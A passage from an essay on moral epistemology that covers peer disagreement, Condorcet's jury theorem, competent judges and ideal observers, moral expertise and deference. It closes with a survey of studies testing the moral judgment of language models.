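The equal weight view also lets you take into account what you learn from the disagreement itself. In an example from David Christensen, you and a friend work out your shares of a modest restaurant bill. You get $28 and she gets $280. You would have said beforehand that if one of her answers struck you as absurd, she was probably the one who had made a mistake, so you may keep your answer. It is harder to dismiss Kelly and McGrath's random killer this way, because he may find our view equally absurd. Friends who split bills eventually discover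 who was wrong, so they can learn how far to trust their sense of absurdity, but nobody has such a record for moral disputes.

### Ann and Beth on abortion

Elga argues that the equal weight view doesn't require people to suspend judgment about nearly every controversial question, even though most of us know someone thoughtful on the other side. In his example, Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these. So even when Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to get that question wrong too. She therefore doesn't count Beth as a peer, and the equal weight view doesn't require her to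 treat Beth's opinion as equal to her own.

One objection is that Ann isn't entitled to assume she is right about souls and rights, because Beth disputes those too. Perhaps she should set aside all the questions they dispute and then ask how good a judge Beth is. Elga answers that this would remove so much of Ann's moral outlook that there would be no fact about what she thinks of Beth's judgment. If so, the equal weight view doesn't require Ann to suspend judgment. But it doesn't give her any reason for confidence either, because with those questions set aside, she seems to have no view of how good a judge she is herself.

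In an earlier paper that Killoren discusses, Sarah McGrath points out that people like Ann and Beth agree on a lot. Both think that slavery is abhorrent, that it is wrong to hurt people for amusement, and that there is always something to be said against lying. This seems to give Ann reason to think Beth is about as likely as she is to get the hard questions right. Elga's reply works only if their disagreements on related moral questions predict Beth's reliability better than this wide agreement does.

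Beth's answers to related questions may be weaker evidence about her judgment than Ann thinks. Suppose Ann can list ten questions on which she believes Beth is mistaken. Ten separate mistakes would be strong evidence of bad judgment. But if all ten answers follow from Beth's belief that human beings have no souls, Ann has counted one disagreement ten times. Some of the questions are also factual, such as when humans begin to feel pain, and Ann might have good reason to defer to Beth on those if Beth is a doctor.

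A slaveholder could have used Elga's reasoning too. He thought abolitionists were wrong about property, race and scripture, so he didn't need to count them as peers on slavery. Elga's reply shows that someone can accept the equal weight view and keep a controversial opinion, but not that the opinion is well supported.

The reply also doesn't justify dismissing disagreement from people who share most of one's outlook. If Ann's closest political ally disagrees with her about abortion and little else, Ann may well count the ally as a peer and have to give the ally's view significant weight. Elga accepts this, and says that his view requires far more deference than most people show.

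### Killoren and the history of slavery

Killoren notices that a single opponent isn't enough to make Ann suspend judgment. If Ann knows ten peers, and nine of them agree with her, equal weight favours her side by ten votes to one. The threat comes from opponents in large numbers, and he builds an argument on the history of slavery:

1. If moral intuition is better than tossing a coin, a person's own intuitions are evidence.
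2. Other people's intuitions count as much as hers, unless there is a reason to give them less weight.
3. There is no such reason when the other people are her peers or superiors.
4. Most of her peers and superiors, counting everyone who has ever lived, have found slavery permissible.
5. So if moral intuition is better than tossing a coin, she should think slavery is probably permissible.

Hardly anyone will accept that slavery is probably permissible, so the argument counts against the claim that intuition is more reliable than a coin toss. One could reject the fourth premise by arguing that people who accepted slavery were worse judges. Killoren finds this surprisingly hard to show without assuming that slavery is wrong. An owner who would condemn the enslavement of his own mother, but can't say how she differs from his slaves, is no more inconsistent than someone who can't explain why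 he treats Switch and Footbridge differently. Owners also knew basic facts, such as that slaves could marry and speak English, and they saw the cruelty at first hand.

Self-interest seems a better reason to discount the owners' opinions. We disqualify a judge who has money at stake without first deciding how the case should end. We would still have to count the many people in slave societies who owned nobody, but the slaves belong in the count too, and few people recorded their opinions.

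Killoren rejects the third premise instead. Suppose someone picks ten people from a crowd of 10,000 of your peers because they find slavery permissible, and introduces them to you. The crowd could contain ten such people even if 99.9% of it condemned slavery, so you learn almost nothing from this *rigged* encounter. Your own intuition did not come to your attention in this way, so you may give it more weight than theirs, even though they are your peers.

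He then argues that evolution may have biased the sample of past moral views we encounter. Suppose a disease kills everyone in Lisa's tribe who finds slavery permissible, and another disease kills everyone in a distant tribe who finds it wrong. When Lisa meets the second tribe, its unanimity should not sway her, since she would have found it even if only 1% of the tribe had originally accepted slavery. But the first disease gives her no reason to distrust her own intuition, because it killed people who disagreed with her without changing her own view. If biological and cultural evolution work in a similar way, people today can discount past acceptance of slavery and keep their own view.

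The analogy is weakest for culture, which mostly spreads moral views by teaching them, not by killing people who disagree. If Lisa's tribe would have taught her to condemn slavery whether or not it was wrong, her intuition is as suspect as anyone's. A survivor from the other tribe could also use Killoren's argument to keep believing that slavery is permissible. Killoren accepts that this survivor and Lisa could both be justified, even after agreeing on all the relevant facts.

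### When agreement is evidence

Elga says that if 99 people you count as peers independently reach a different answer from yours, their answer should far outweigh your own. The reasoning goes back to Condorcet. Suppose an odd number of judges answer a yes-or-no question. Each has the same probability *p* of being right, and the judges are *independent*, meaning that whether one is right doesn't affect how likely another is to be right. Condorcet proved that if *p* is above 0.5, the majority is more likely to be right than a single judge, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of judges grows. If *p* is below 0.5, that chance approaches zero.

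With three judges who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65% of the time. With 101 judges, we calculate the majority's chance of being right by adding the probabilities of 51 through 101 correct answers. The probability of exactly *k* correct answers is the number of ways to choose *k* judges from 101, multiplied by 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ.

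| The 101 judges | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Independent, each right 60% of the time | about 98% |
| All copying one of three independent sources, each right 60% of the time | about 65% |
| Independent, each right 40% of the time | about 2% |

The copiers do no better than the three judges because there are only three opinions among them. Even the 65% assumes that no source is copied by more than half of them. If 51 or more people copy the same source, the majority is right only when that source is, which is 60% of the time.

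The 98% also applies only before we know how the judges voted. If the vote is 51 to 50, fifty votes on each side cancel out, and the result is only as much evidence as one judge's opinion. Someone who began with even odds should then be 60% confident that the majority is right. If the vote is 60 to 41, the majority has 19 extra votes, and the same person should put the odds that it is right at 1.5¹⁹ to 1, or more than 2,000 to 1.

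To apply the theorem to ethics, we would need to know that people are right more than half the time, and nobody has been able to measure how often they are. A large survey doesn't help much. In the 42 countries, 81% of people favoured turning the trolley in Switch. With thousands of independent respondents, we would expect about that share if turning it is right and each person had an 81% chance of being right, but also if turning it is wrong and each person had a 19% chance of being right.

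The people in these surveys are not independent of one another either. Of the 1,785 philosophers who completed the PhilPapers Survey, 1,004 worked in the United States and 1,430 identified with the analytic tradition, the dominant one in English-speaking philosophy. Many of them probably learned about Footbridge from the same few articles. Agreement between language models and people is likewise weak support for the judgments of either, because the models learned from what people wrote.

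Agreement can be good evidence even when it rests on a shared source. If 101 mathematicians agree because they have all checked the same proof, they are probably right. But most of the support comes from the proof, and the last mathematician to check it adds very little.

### Convergence across cultures and over time

The trolley cases rank in the same order in 42 countries. Awad and colleagues attribute this to basic cognitive processes that people everywhere share. If they are right, the countries are closer to one source of evidence than to 42, and their agreement is little evidence about whether that source is reliable. The participants had also all found the same website, which may be another way they are alike.

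Michael Huemer makes a more ambitious argument from agreement over time. Over the centuries, many societies have moved towards broadly liberal values, such as the equality of persons and opposition to needless violence. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, he argues that this trend supports moral realism:

1. Human values have become more liberal in many societies over a long period.
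2. Those who trace moral beliefs to emotions instilled by genes and culture can't explain why values should keep moving in this direction.
3. If liberal values are objectively correct, and people have some ability to see this, the trend is what we should expect.
4. So the best explanation is that people have gradually been discovering the moral truth.

This replies directly to Harman by claiming that moral facts do help explain something we observe. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, disputes the second and third premises. He argues that realism fits the history less well than Huemer suggests, and that antirealists have more ways to explain it than they have realised.

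One rival explanation is power. Britain used treaties and its navy to press other countries to give up the slave trade, and empires imposed their laws on their colonies. If dozens of countries changed their laws under pressure from a few, they resemble the 101 judges who copied three sources. But power doesn't explain why the powerful countries took up liberal values.

Trade may explain some of that. Merchants who deal with foreigners gain from rules that protect both sides, and a country that lets people work and trade freely may grow richer and attract imitators. Trade does less to explain concern for those who have little to trade, such as animals or people with severe disabilities.

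A third explanation is shared psychology. Nearly everyone hates being beaten or owned, so as more people learn to read, organise and vote, we would expect laws to move towards protecting them from both. Sympathy could explain why some people who had nothing to gain joined the campaigns. This explanation doesn't assume that liberal values are correct. A realist can say that sympathy helps people notice what is really wrong, but then needs to show that the wrongness explains something that the suffering and the sympathy don't.

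These explanations can all be partly true, and together they make the trend much less surprising even if there are no objective moral facts. Suppose someone thinks the trend had a 60% chance if liberal realism is true and a 40% chance if it isn't. If she began with even odds, she should now be 60% confident of liberal realism. For stronger support, Huemer needs examples of societies that became liberal without outside pressure or contact, or whose people accepted liberal values even though this left them worse off in the long run.

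The timing of the trend is also a problem for Huemer. If people can see that slavery is wrong, it is odd that so many societies practised it for so long. Huemer can answer that self-interest and custom kept people from seeing this until social conditions changed. That is plausible, but his opponents use the same changes he would cite, such as wider education and less dependence on slave labour, to explain the trend without moral facts.

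## Competent judges, expertise and deference

Majority opinion and historical trends are weak evidence about morality unless the people involved tend to judge well. We have no independent set of correct moral answers to check their judgments against, but we can look at how they judge. We can tell before a match that someone who has bet on one of the teams is a bad choice of referee, whatever he goes on to decide. Some philosophers think we can assess moral judges in the same way.

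### Rawls's competent judges

Twenty years before *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls proposed a test of this kind in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). His competent moral judge has four traits, each to a sufficient degree:

1. She is at least normally intelligent.
2. She knows what an average person knows about the world, and she knows the facts of the case.
3. She is reasonable. She follows the evidence, looks for reasons on each side, is willing to change her mind, and tries to allow for her own biases.
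4. She has *sympathetic knowledge* of the interests in conflict, from experience or imagination, and considers each as carefully as if it were her own.

Rawls then gives seven conditions that a judgment must meet to count as considered. Suppose Helen, a retired teacher with all four traits, sits on a hospital ethics committee. A liver has become available. Tom will probably die within weeks without it, but he has started drinking again. Grace could wait a little longer and would probably live longer with the liver than Tom would. Helen judges that Tom should have it.

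| Rawls's condition | Does Helen's judgment meet it? |
|---|---|
| The judge will not suffer for her verdict | Yes, if she is a volunteer; perhaps not if she is a nurse who works for the transplant surgeon |
| She has nothing personal to gain from it | Yes, unless she knows one of the patients |
| The case is real, and preferably familiar and not especially difficult | It is real but difficult |
| She has inquired into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to speak | Only if the committee hears from both patients |
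| She feels certain | Perhaps not |
| Competent judges elsewhere and at other times agree about similar cases | Probably not |
| She did not reach it by consciously applying ethical principles | Not if she followed a written policy on drinking |

These conditions exclude much of what an ethics committee does, since cases tend to reach it because they are hard and disputed. But Rawls doesn't say the excluded judgments are mistaken. He wants to collect judgments that are likely to be correct, find principles that would yield the same verdicts, and use those principles to justify decisions. A verdict that Helen derived from a principle couldn't test that principle, so Rawls leaves it out.

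Rawls's 1951 conditions for considered judgments exclude verdicts on imaginary cases, because he wanted judgments about problems that people know and have had a chance to think about. Anyone who adopted these conditions would have to disregard every verdict on the trolley cases Switch and Footbridge.

Helen could do everything right and still fail the sixth condition, because it depends on whether other competent judges agree with her. Rawls includes it because it seems unreasonable to be confident in a judgment that competent people dispute. That is sensible, but agreement among judges is stronger evidence if they reached it independently.

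Rawls defines competent judges by traits that, he says, experience shows people need in order to come to know things. He does not define them by their verdicts or principles, because he wants to support principles by showing that competent judges already apply them intuitively. That would be circular if accepting the principles made the judges competent. He contrasts his approach with ideologies, which reserve moral knowledge for a particular race or class.

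This defence works well for the first three traits. Intelligence, knowledge and an open mind help detectives and doctors, whose conclusions we can often check. The fourth trait, sympathy, is different because an engineer can design a sound bridge without caring equally about everyone who will cross it. Rawls says people believe sympathetic habits are necessary for fair decisions. But a slaveholder who thought slaves' interests deserved less care than his own would not accept sympathy as a mark of competence, so the test is not morally neutral.

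Rawls's later accounts emphasize the conditions of judging more than the judge. Cloos wants to bring the competent judge back into reflective equilibrium to help explain why considered judgments deserve any weight. This would partly meet Brandt's demand for such an explanation, provided that the judge's traits make her judgments more likely to be true.

### Firth's ideal observer

In 1952 Roderick Firth described a judge with similar traits but without human limits. His *ideal observer* knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine the experience of everyone an act affects. The observer is also *disinterested*, with no special concern for any particular person, and *dispassionate*, with no emotions such as jealousy or personal hatred. The observer always reacts the same way to the same act, and is otherwise a normal human being. Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*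 quotes Firth's admission that any plausible description of such an observer will be "a partial description of God".

Rawls treats the verdicts of competent judges as evidence for moral principles. Firth goes further and says that to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, so the observer can't be mistaken about what is wrong.

Helen can't know whether Tom will stop drinking or exactly how long either patient would live. She can perhaps imagine Tom's fear, or Grace's, but not the experiences of both families at once. She can do better on the other three traits by asking whether she would give the same verdict if Tom were her brother, noticing whether she resents drinkers because she once lived with one, and comparing her verdict with the one she gave in a similar case last year.

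Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, argues that a person who is far from ideal can still find out what an ideal observer would approve of. Helen, the paper's example of such a person, needs only to predict the observer's reaction, not to share its point of view, just as we can predict how a bat will behave without being able to echolocate. Firth's theory is about what makes acts right, and it doesn't require anyone to imagine being omniscient. Helen can use ordinary methods, such as talking to people who may notice a prejudice of hers that she can't see.

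The comparison with bats is too favourable, because biologists have watched bats and can check their predictions, whereas nobody has watched an ideal observer. Kawall thinks that a well-informed person of good character can usually predict reliably how an ideal observer would react. That may be true, but it is no easier to establish than the claim that such a person reliably judges what is right.

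### Enoch's question

One could also describe an observer who is omniscient, proud and vengeful. A defender of Firth has to explain why the disinterested observer's reactions determine what is right and the vengeful one's don't.

David Enoch raised this problem in 2005 for any theory on which the responses of idealised people make something right or good. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, recounts his example of a watch. It makes sense to charge the battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, a flat battery would be no reason to distrust it. Applied to moral judges, Enoch's question leads to a dilemma:

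1. We choose the conditions on a good judge either because judges who meet them tend to find the moral truth, or for some other reason.
2. If we choose them because they lead to the truth, then the truth does not depend on the judges' reactions, and we must already have some grasp of it to know which conditions lead there.
3. If we choose them for another reason, we need to explain why that reason gives the judges authority.

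Enoch, a realist, holds that moral truth doesn't depend on anyone's reactions. But a realist still has to explain how we know which conditions make moral judgments more accurate. We know that a charged battery makes a watch more accurate because people have compared watches with other clocks. Rawls can point to experience outside ethics, where people judge better when they are informed and have no stake in the outcome. This is Sinhababu's method again, and it has the same weakness, since nobody has shown that what improves accuracy about other subjects also improves it about morality.

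Someone who takes the other option might say that the conditions yield plausible verdicts. Enoch answers that giving the right answers isn't enough to support a theory, because we could in principle construct many theories that do so. (It also takes moral judgment to say which verdicts are plausible.) Another suggestion is that the conditions match how people already justify their beliefs. When we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully and trust the resulting judgment more. Enoch thinks people do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent fact to discover. He concedes that his objection doesn't work against someone who openly proposes to revise our ordinary understanding of value.

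Sobel offers a different reason for idealising. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, we might have her cleanse her palate between tastes, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order. These precautions make sense even if only her own preference makes a flavour best for her. They give her an accurate idea of what she is choosing between, and they don't require the experimenter to know which flavour she should prefer.

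This seems to be a good answer for theories of personal well-being, Sobel's subject. It explains why Helen should know the survival rates and imagine what each patient is going through, but not why she should be disinterested. A man can know exactly what he and a stranger would each experience and still prefer that the stranger suffer. To say that his preference has no moral authority, we need the further claim that morality requires impartiality.

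Ben-Moshe finds a possible source for that claim in Adam Smith, who based his standard on ordinary social life. People see their own conduct through the eyes of others, but they notice that actual onlookers are often ill-informed or have a stake in the matter. Because they want to deserve praise, not just receive it, they come to imagine a well-informed, impartial spectator. On this account, the conditions are corrections that people already have reason to make.

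Slaveholders might imagine a spectator who is impartial only among slaveholders. Ben-Moshe answers that a *universal* impartial spectator considers everyone an act affects, without arbitrarily leaving anyone out. That is surely the better spectator, but calling the exclusion of slaves arbitrary is a moral judgment, and a slaveholder who wanted only to deserve the praise of his equals might not make it.

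### The credentials problem

A *moral expert*, as the term is used here, is someone whose moral judgments are much more reliable than most people's, at least on some questions. This is different from knowing a lot of moral philosophy or behaving well. A scholar who knows everything Kant wrote may still judge Helen's case badly, and someone who judges well may lack the will to do what she knows is right.

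Even if there are moral experts, the rest of us may be unable to find them. The philosopher Michael Cholbi calls this the *credentials problem*. It doesn't arise for weather forecasters, because anyone can check their record. Suppose that half of all forecasters are right about rain on 80% of days and the other half on 60%, and that the days are independent. If a forecaster you know nothing about is right on 16 of the next 20 days, the probability that she is one of the better ones rises from 50% to 86%.

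Helen's colleagues can't count her correct verdicts in this way. They could choose the adviser who agrees with them most often, but a bad judge who did that would choose another bad judge. They could ask someone to recommend an expert, but they would then need to know that that person is good at recognising moral expertise. Recommendations of forecasters also depend on other people's judgment, but ultimately someone has checked the forecasts against the weather.

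Four things that a non-expert *can* often check might partly replace a track record.

Consistency is more useful for ruling out poor judges than for identifying good ones. As a made-up example, suppose that a good judge has a 10% chance of contradicting herself during a long interview and a poor judge has a 40% chance. If you started with even odds that someone was a good judge, a contradiction should lower your confidence to 20%, but the absence of one should raise it only to 60%.

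*Factual knowledge* matters because a doctor who knows the survival rates will make fewer mistakes about derived moral claims than someone who guesses the rates. But two doctors who know the same rates can disagree about whether drinking should count against Tom. Helen can also ask a doctor for the figures without asking for his moral opinion.

The *quality of someone's arguments* is harder for an outsider to assess. Helen may notice that a conclusion doesn't follow, or that one adviser keeps avoiding the other's objection. But if both arguments are valid, she has to decide whose moral premises are true, which is the question she wanted an expert to answer. A practised debater may also argue better than someone with sounder judgment.

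*Absence of interest* removes a familiar cause of error, but people with no personal interest in a question often know less about what is at stake. Tom's wife is not impartial, but she may know better than anyone on the committee what he is like when he tries to stop drinking. Margaret Urban Walker, whom Kawall quotes, similarly says that close friends, parents and counsellors have special opportunities to learn what a situation is like for the people in it.

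Kelly and McGrath's random killer could pass all four tests. We reject him as an adviser because we are sure his conclusion is wrong, so in practice we use our own moral judgment to decide whose judgment to trust. This lets us rule out advisers with monstrous views, but it helps much less when two decent advisers disagree about the liver.

### Studies of ethicists

Professional ethicists look like good candidates for moral expertise. They spend years comparing cases and looking for inconsistencies, usually with no personal stake in the answer. If this training improves moral judgment, we might expect their verdicts to depend less on the order in which they consider the cases.

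In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether the order of cases affects philosophers' moral judgments less than other people's. They studied 324 philosophers, 753 academics in other fields and 1,389 non-academics. Participants judged pairs of cases involving distinctions philosophers have long discussed, such as those between harming someone as a means and as a side effect, between acting and failing to act, and between good and bad luck after careless behavior. The researchers recorded whether participants judged the two cases in each pair to be morally equivalent. Changing the order of the cases affected the judgments of all three groups by a similar amount. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, which is a problem for anyone who expects experts to correct unstable verdicts by appealing to stable principles.

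Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested whether reflection makes philosophers' judgments less sensitive to the order and wording of cases. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This did not reduce the effects of order or wording. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue.

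Training may sometimes change a bias without removing it. In the experiment about shooting one captive to save the rest, 36% of philosophers said that "you" were obliged to shoot and 9% said that Jim was, while other people showed the opposite pattern.

In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann reported somewhat better results for experts. They tested ethicists and lay people for five well-known biases. Some of the biases affected the ethicists too, but in some cases the ethicists had a slight advantage. So it is too strong to say that ethical training makes no difference, but a slight advantage on some tests is hardly a reason to let ethicists settle moral questions for everyone else.

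None of these experiments measures what proportion of moral judgments are true. Philosophers may also be better at seeing which considerations bear on a new problem, and a survey about familiar dilemmas would not show this.

Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust studied ethicists' conduct instead. They surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments about matters such as voting, giving to charity, eating meat, and keeping in touch with their mothers. Where possible, they also checked what people did, for example by sending emails that appeared to come from students and counting the replies. The ethicists did not behave significantly better than both other groups on any issue.

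The gap between opinion and conduct was clearest for eating meat. Sixty per cent of the ethicists said it was bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the other professors. But 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the other professors. Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. They also found that ethicists mostly behaved no better than other professors, although the ethicists in their study reported eating less meat.

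It isn't clear what this implies about ethicists' judgment. If eating meat is wrong, the American ethicists were more often right about it than their colleagues, but many of them acted against their own opinion. Their conduct counts against their expertise only if people who can tell what is right usually do it.

Researchers have tested the work of hospital ethicists more directly. In a randomised trial that Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues published in 2003, 551 intensive-care patients whose treatment had caused a conflict over values received either an ethics consultation or the usual care. The consultations made no difference to how many patients died. Among those who died in hospital, patients in the consultation group spent about three fewer days there and 1.7 fewer days on a ventilator. Most of the staff and families involved found the consultations helpful. But the shorter treatment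 counts as a success only if the extra days were not worth having, which is partly a moral question.

### Deferring to a better judge

*Moral deference* is accepting a moral claim because someone else, or a machine, asserts it. Helen would defer if she voted to give Grace the liver only because a more experienced colleague said Grace should have it. She would not be deferring if his reasons convinced her.

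Many people find deference about moral questions odd even when they would readily defer about medicine. The philosopher Alison Hills tries to explain why with the example of Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat but begins to wonder whether eating it is wrong. She doesn't think the question through. She asks a friend whom she knows to be reliable, and when the friend tells her that it is wrong, she believes it. Hills allows that Eleanor may now *know* that eating meat is wrong. Her argument is about what Eleanor still lacks:

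1. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in her own words and can draw the right conclusions about similar cases.
2. Learning from a reliable source that an act is wrong does not give her these abilities.
3. People need moral understanding to do the right thing for the right reasons and to justify what they do to others.
4. So they have strong reason to think moral questions through for themselves, even when they could get knowledge by deferring.

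The second premise looks right. Eleanor can't explain why she should stop eating beef, and she doesn't know whether to stop eating fish or wearing leather. If Helen merely defers to her colleague, she can tell Tom's wife only that an expert disagreed with her.

The argument is less persuasive as a reason not to *believe* a reliable source. Eleanor can give up meat tonight because her friend says eating it is wrong, and still spend the next month trying to understand why. Suppose Helen and her colleague independently judge which of two patients should have a liver, and Helen is right in 60% of such cases and her colleague in 90%. When they disagree and exactly one of them is right, the chance that it is her colleague is 0.36 / 0.42, or about 86%. If Helen follows her own judgment in these cases, the wrong patient will usually get the liver.

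Enoch argues for moral deference on the grounds that someone who makes up his own mind when he could have relied on a better judge puts other people at greater risk of being wronged, and the value of his own understanding doesn't seem to justify that. Hills can reply that people who always defer may lose the ability to judge, and may not notice when their adviser makes a mistake. That is a good reason for Helen to form her own view before hearing her colleague's, but not to vote for her own view once she knows that his is more likely to be right.

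This all assumes that Helen knows who the better judge is. The credentials problem makes that hard to know, which may be a large part of why moral deference seems odd. But the problem doesn't give her a reason to rely on her own judgment instead, because she has no record of her own correct verdicts either. If she is tired, knows less than her colleague about the patients and is fond of one of them, she has some reason to trust him more than herself.

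People sometimes have a weaker kind of record. Enoch imagines someone who supported several wars at first but later came to think they were wrong, while his friend opposed them from the start. When the next war comes, he has reason to take his friend's opposition seriously even if the war seems justified to him. This record depends on his own later judgments, which may be mistaken, and his friend may have talked him into them. The record is better evidence if he changed his mind because he learned something about the wars, such as how many civilians they killed.

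## Testing the moral competence of language models

Helen could also describe Tom and Grace to a language model and ask which of them should have the liver. Many people already ask such models moral questions, and researchers have tried to find out how good the answers are. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test the moral judgment of language models. Three-quarters of the papers compared the models' verdicts with some reference standard, such as the answers of people recruited online. Only 41% looked at whether the verdicts were consistent, and 4% at whether a model can tell that it needs more information. A reference standard is only as reliable as the judges who supplied it.

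### Performance and competence

A model shows *moral performance* if it produces morally acceptable outputs, and *moral competence* if it produces them because of the considerations that make them acceptable. Haas and colleagues drew this distinction in *Nature* in February 2026. The team includes the philosopher Joshua May, who proposed the dilemma for debunking arguments, and researchers at Google DeepMind.

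A model might condemn the push in Footbridge because a man would die, or because the texts about footbridges and trolleys in its training data usually condemn the push. Replacing the man with a heavy sack of sand would help show which. A competent judge should stop objecting, and a model that still objects was probably responding to something other than the man's death.

The distinction matters because people want to use models on cases that nobody has tested. If a competent model and one that merely repeats familiar verdicts would both pass a set of famous dilemmas 95% of the time, a pass is no evidence of competence and is little help in predicting how the model will handle Tom and Grace. According to the UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site that interviewed May, the authors think competence is likely to be the best evidence of reliable performance at scale.

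They describe three difficulties in testing for moral competence. First, models can imitate moral reasoning from their training data, which include most of the standard test questions and commentary on them. Second, many considerations can bear on a case, and they interact. For example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but not if you are planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Third, moral standards vary between cultures and areas of life, so a question may have several acceptable answers.

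For the first difficulty, researchers have proposed new cases designed so that imitation will fail. In one, artificial insemination makes a father also a half-brother. A model relying on surface resemblance might confuse this with incest, though no relatives have had sex. For the second, they suggest changing one feature of a case at a time, some relevant and some not, and checking whether the verdict changes when it should. They would also vary the wording and format, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or asked for a short reply. They don't think better tests can remove the third difficulty, but they suggest an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures. May doubts that any current system is morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

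These tests would still depend on moral judgment. Somebody has to decide which features are morally relevant. That is easy for days of the week but not for bodily force in Footbridge. The definition of competence also includes morally acceptable outputs, so a test needs some way to recognise them.

### Agreement with human verdicts

Most researchers have tested performance, usually by comparing a model's verdict with the majority's. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, also considered how much people disagree. They collected posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The final set has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgments from readers, an average of 32 per dilemma. They gave each dilemma to ten models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral, Llama, DBRX and Qwen families, as many times as readers had judged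 it.

The measure was the gap between the share of readers who called the behaviour acceptable and the share of the model's answers that did. For example, if 70% of readers and 95% of a model's answers call it acceptable, the gap is 25 percentage points. The best single models, which included GPT-4o mini, o1 and o3-mini, had an average gap of 25 points. Claude models averaged 28, and a panel that pooled different models' answers averaged 22.

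The models' judgments were close to the readers' when nearly all the readers agreed. When the readers were almost evenly split, the gap rose to about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the panel, because the models often kept giving one answer, usually "acceptable". The models' explanations were also less varied. Their ten most-cited values made up 81.6% of all their mentions of values, compared with 35.2% for the readers' top ten. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the readers'.

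These models reflect divided opinion badly, but this doesn't show that they judge badly. If half the readers think that a man wronged his brother and half think he didn't, a good judge would decide which side was right, or say that she couldn't tell, rather than give each answer half the time. The models' narrow range of values is more worrying in an adviser, since someone with a hard decision may need to hear about a consideration that most people overlook.

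Close agreement would not show that a model judges well, either. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compares such a model to a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. That system would reproduce people's mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. Similarly, a model that perfectly matched opinion in a slave society would have approved of slavery.

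### Rated advice and scored reasons

Researchers can also ask people to rate a model's advice. In 2025, Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice with that of The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column, and found that people rated the model's slightly higher. *Position* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) cites this study as evidence that people see such systems as comparable to expert ethicists. But the ratings measure how good the advice seems, so the credentials problem applies, and raters may score an answer higher than its verdict deserves because it is fluent.

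Chiu and colleagues tried to make the scoring less impressionistic with *MoReBench* (2025), a test that scores a model's reasoning rather than its verdict. According to *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review by Kilov's research group, MINT Lab, the test has 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 criteria written by experts, or about 23 per scenario. For the liver case, one criterion might be that the answer considers how likely Tom is to keep drinking. A language model checks which criteria each answer meets.

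To test this automatic judge, the researchers had two human experts independently grade answers by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1. The experts' agreement was 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests it is fairly clear whether an answer meets a criterion, but not that the criteria are the right ones.

MINT Lab reports that models met an average of 77.5% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 41.5% of those about logical reasoning. Larger models did not always do better. The lab concludes that models have learned to produce inoffensive answers without the reasoning that would support them.

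That conclusion may be too harsh. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reanalyses the test and attributes part of the low scores to how the experts worded the criteria and what they left out. A model that offers a good reason missing from the list gets no credit for it. The reanalysis finds that current models can identify moral considerations and weigh them reasonably, at least in structured dilemmas that ask for explicit moral analysis. Kierans and colleagues identify a different flaw. *MoReBench* adjusts scores for length so that answers don't score higher just for being longer, but this rewards brief answers that meet the criteria without revealing much of the reasoning. A checklist also can't easily distinguish an answer that uses a consideration from one that only mentions it.

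### Finding what matters in a case

Written dilemmas usually leave out irrelevant details, so the writer has already done part of the moral reasoning by deciding what matters. Kilov and colleagues wanted to test whether language models can do that part too. They divide moral competence into five tasks: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, giving reasons why they matter, reaching an overall judgment, and noticing what further information would help.

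In the first experiment, six models and 22 people without philosophical training responded to 12 published vignettes. The researchers chose the best human answer to each vignette, so the models' answers were compared with better-than-average human ones. Then 590 other people compared answers two at a time, without being asked which verdict was correct.

| Task | Models that did significantly better than the human answers |
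|---|---|
| Identifying features | GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Weighing them | GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Giving reasons | GPT-4o |
| Reaching a judgment | Llama 3.3 |
| Noticing missing information | DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash |

No model's answers did significantly worse than the human answers on any task, but the models' advantages were modest. The largest was GPT-4o's in identifying features, where raters would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time. The raters also disagreed a good deal. On average, 72% of those who compared the same two answers chose the more popular one. With about a dozen raters per comparison, random choices would have produced just over 60%.

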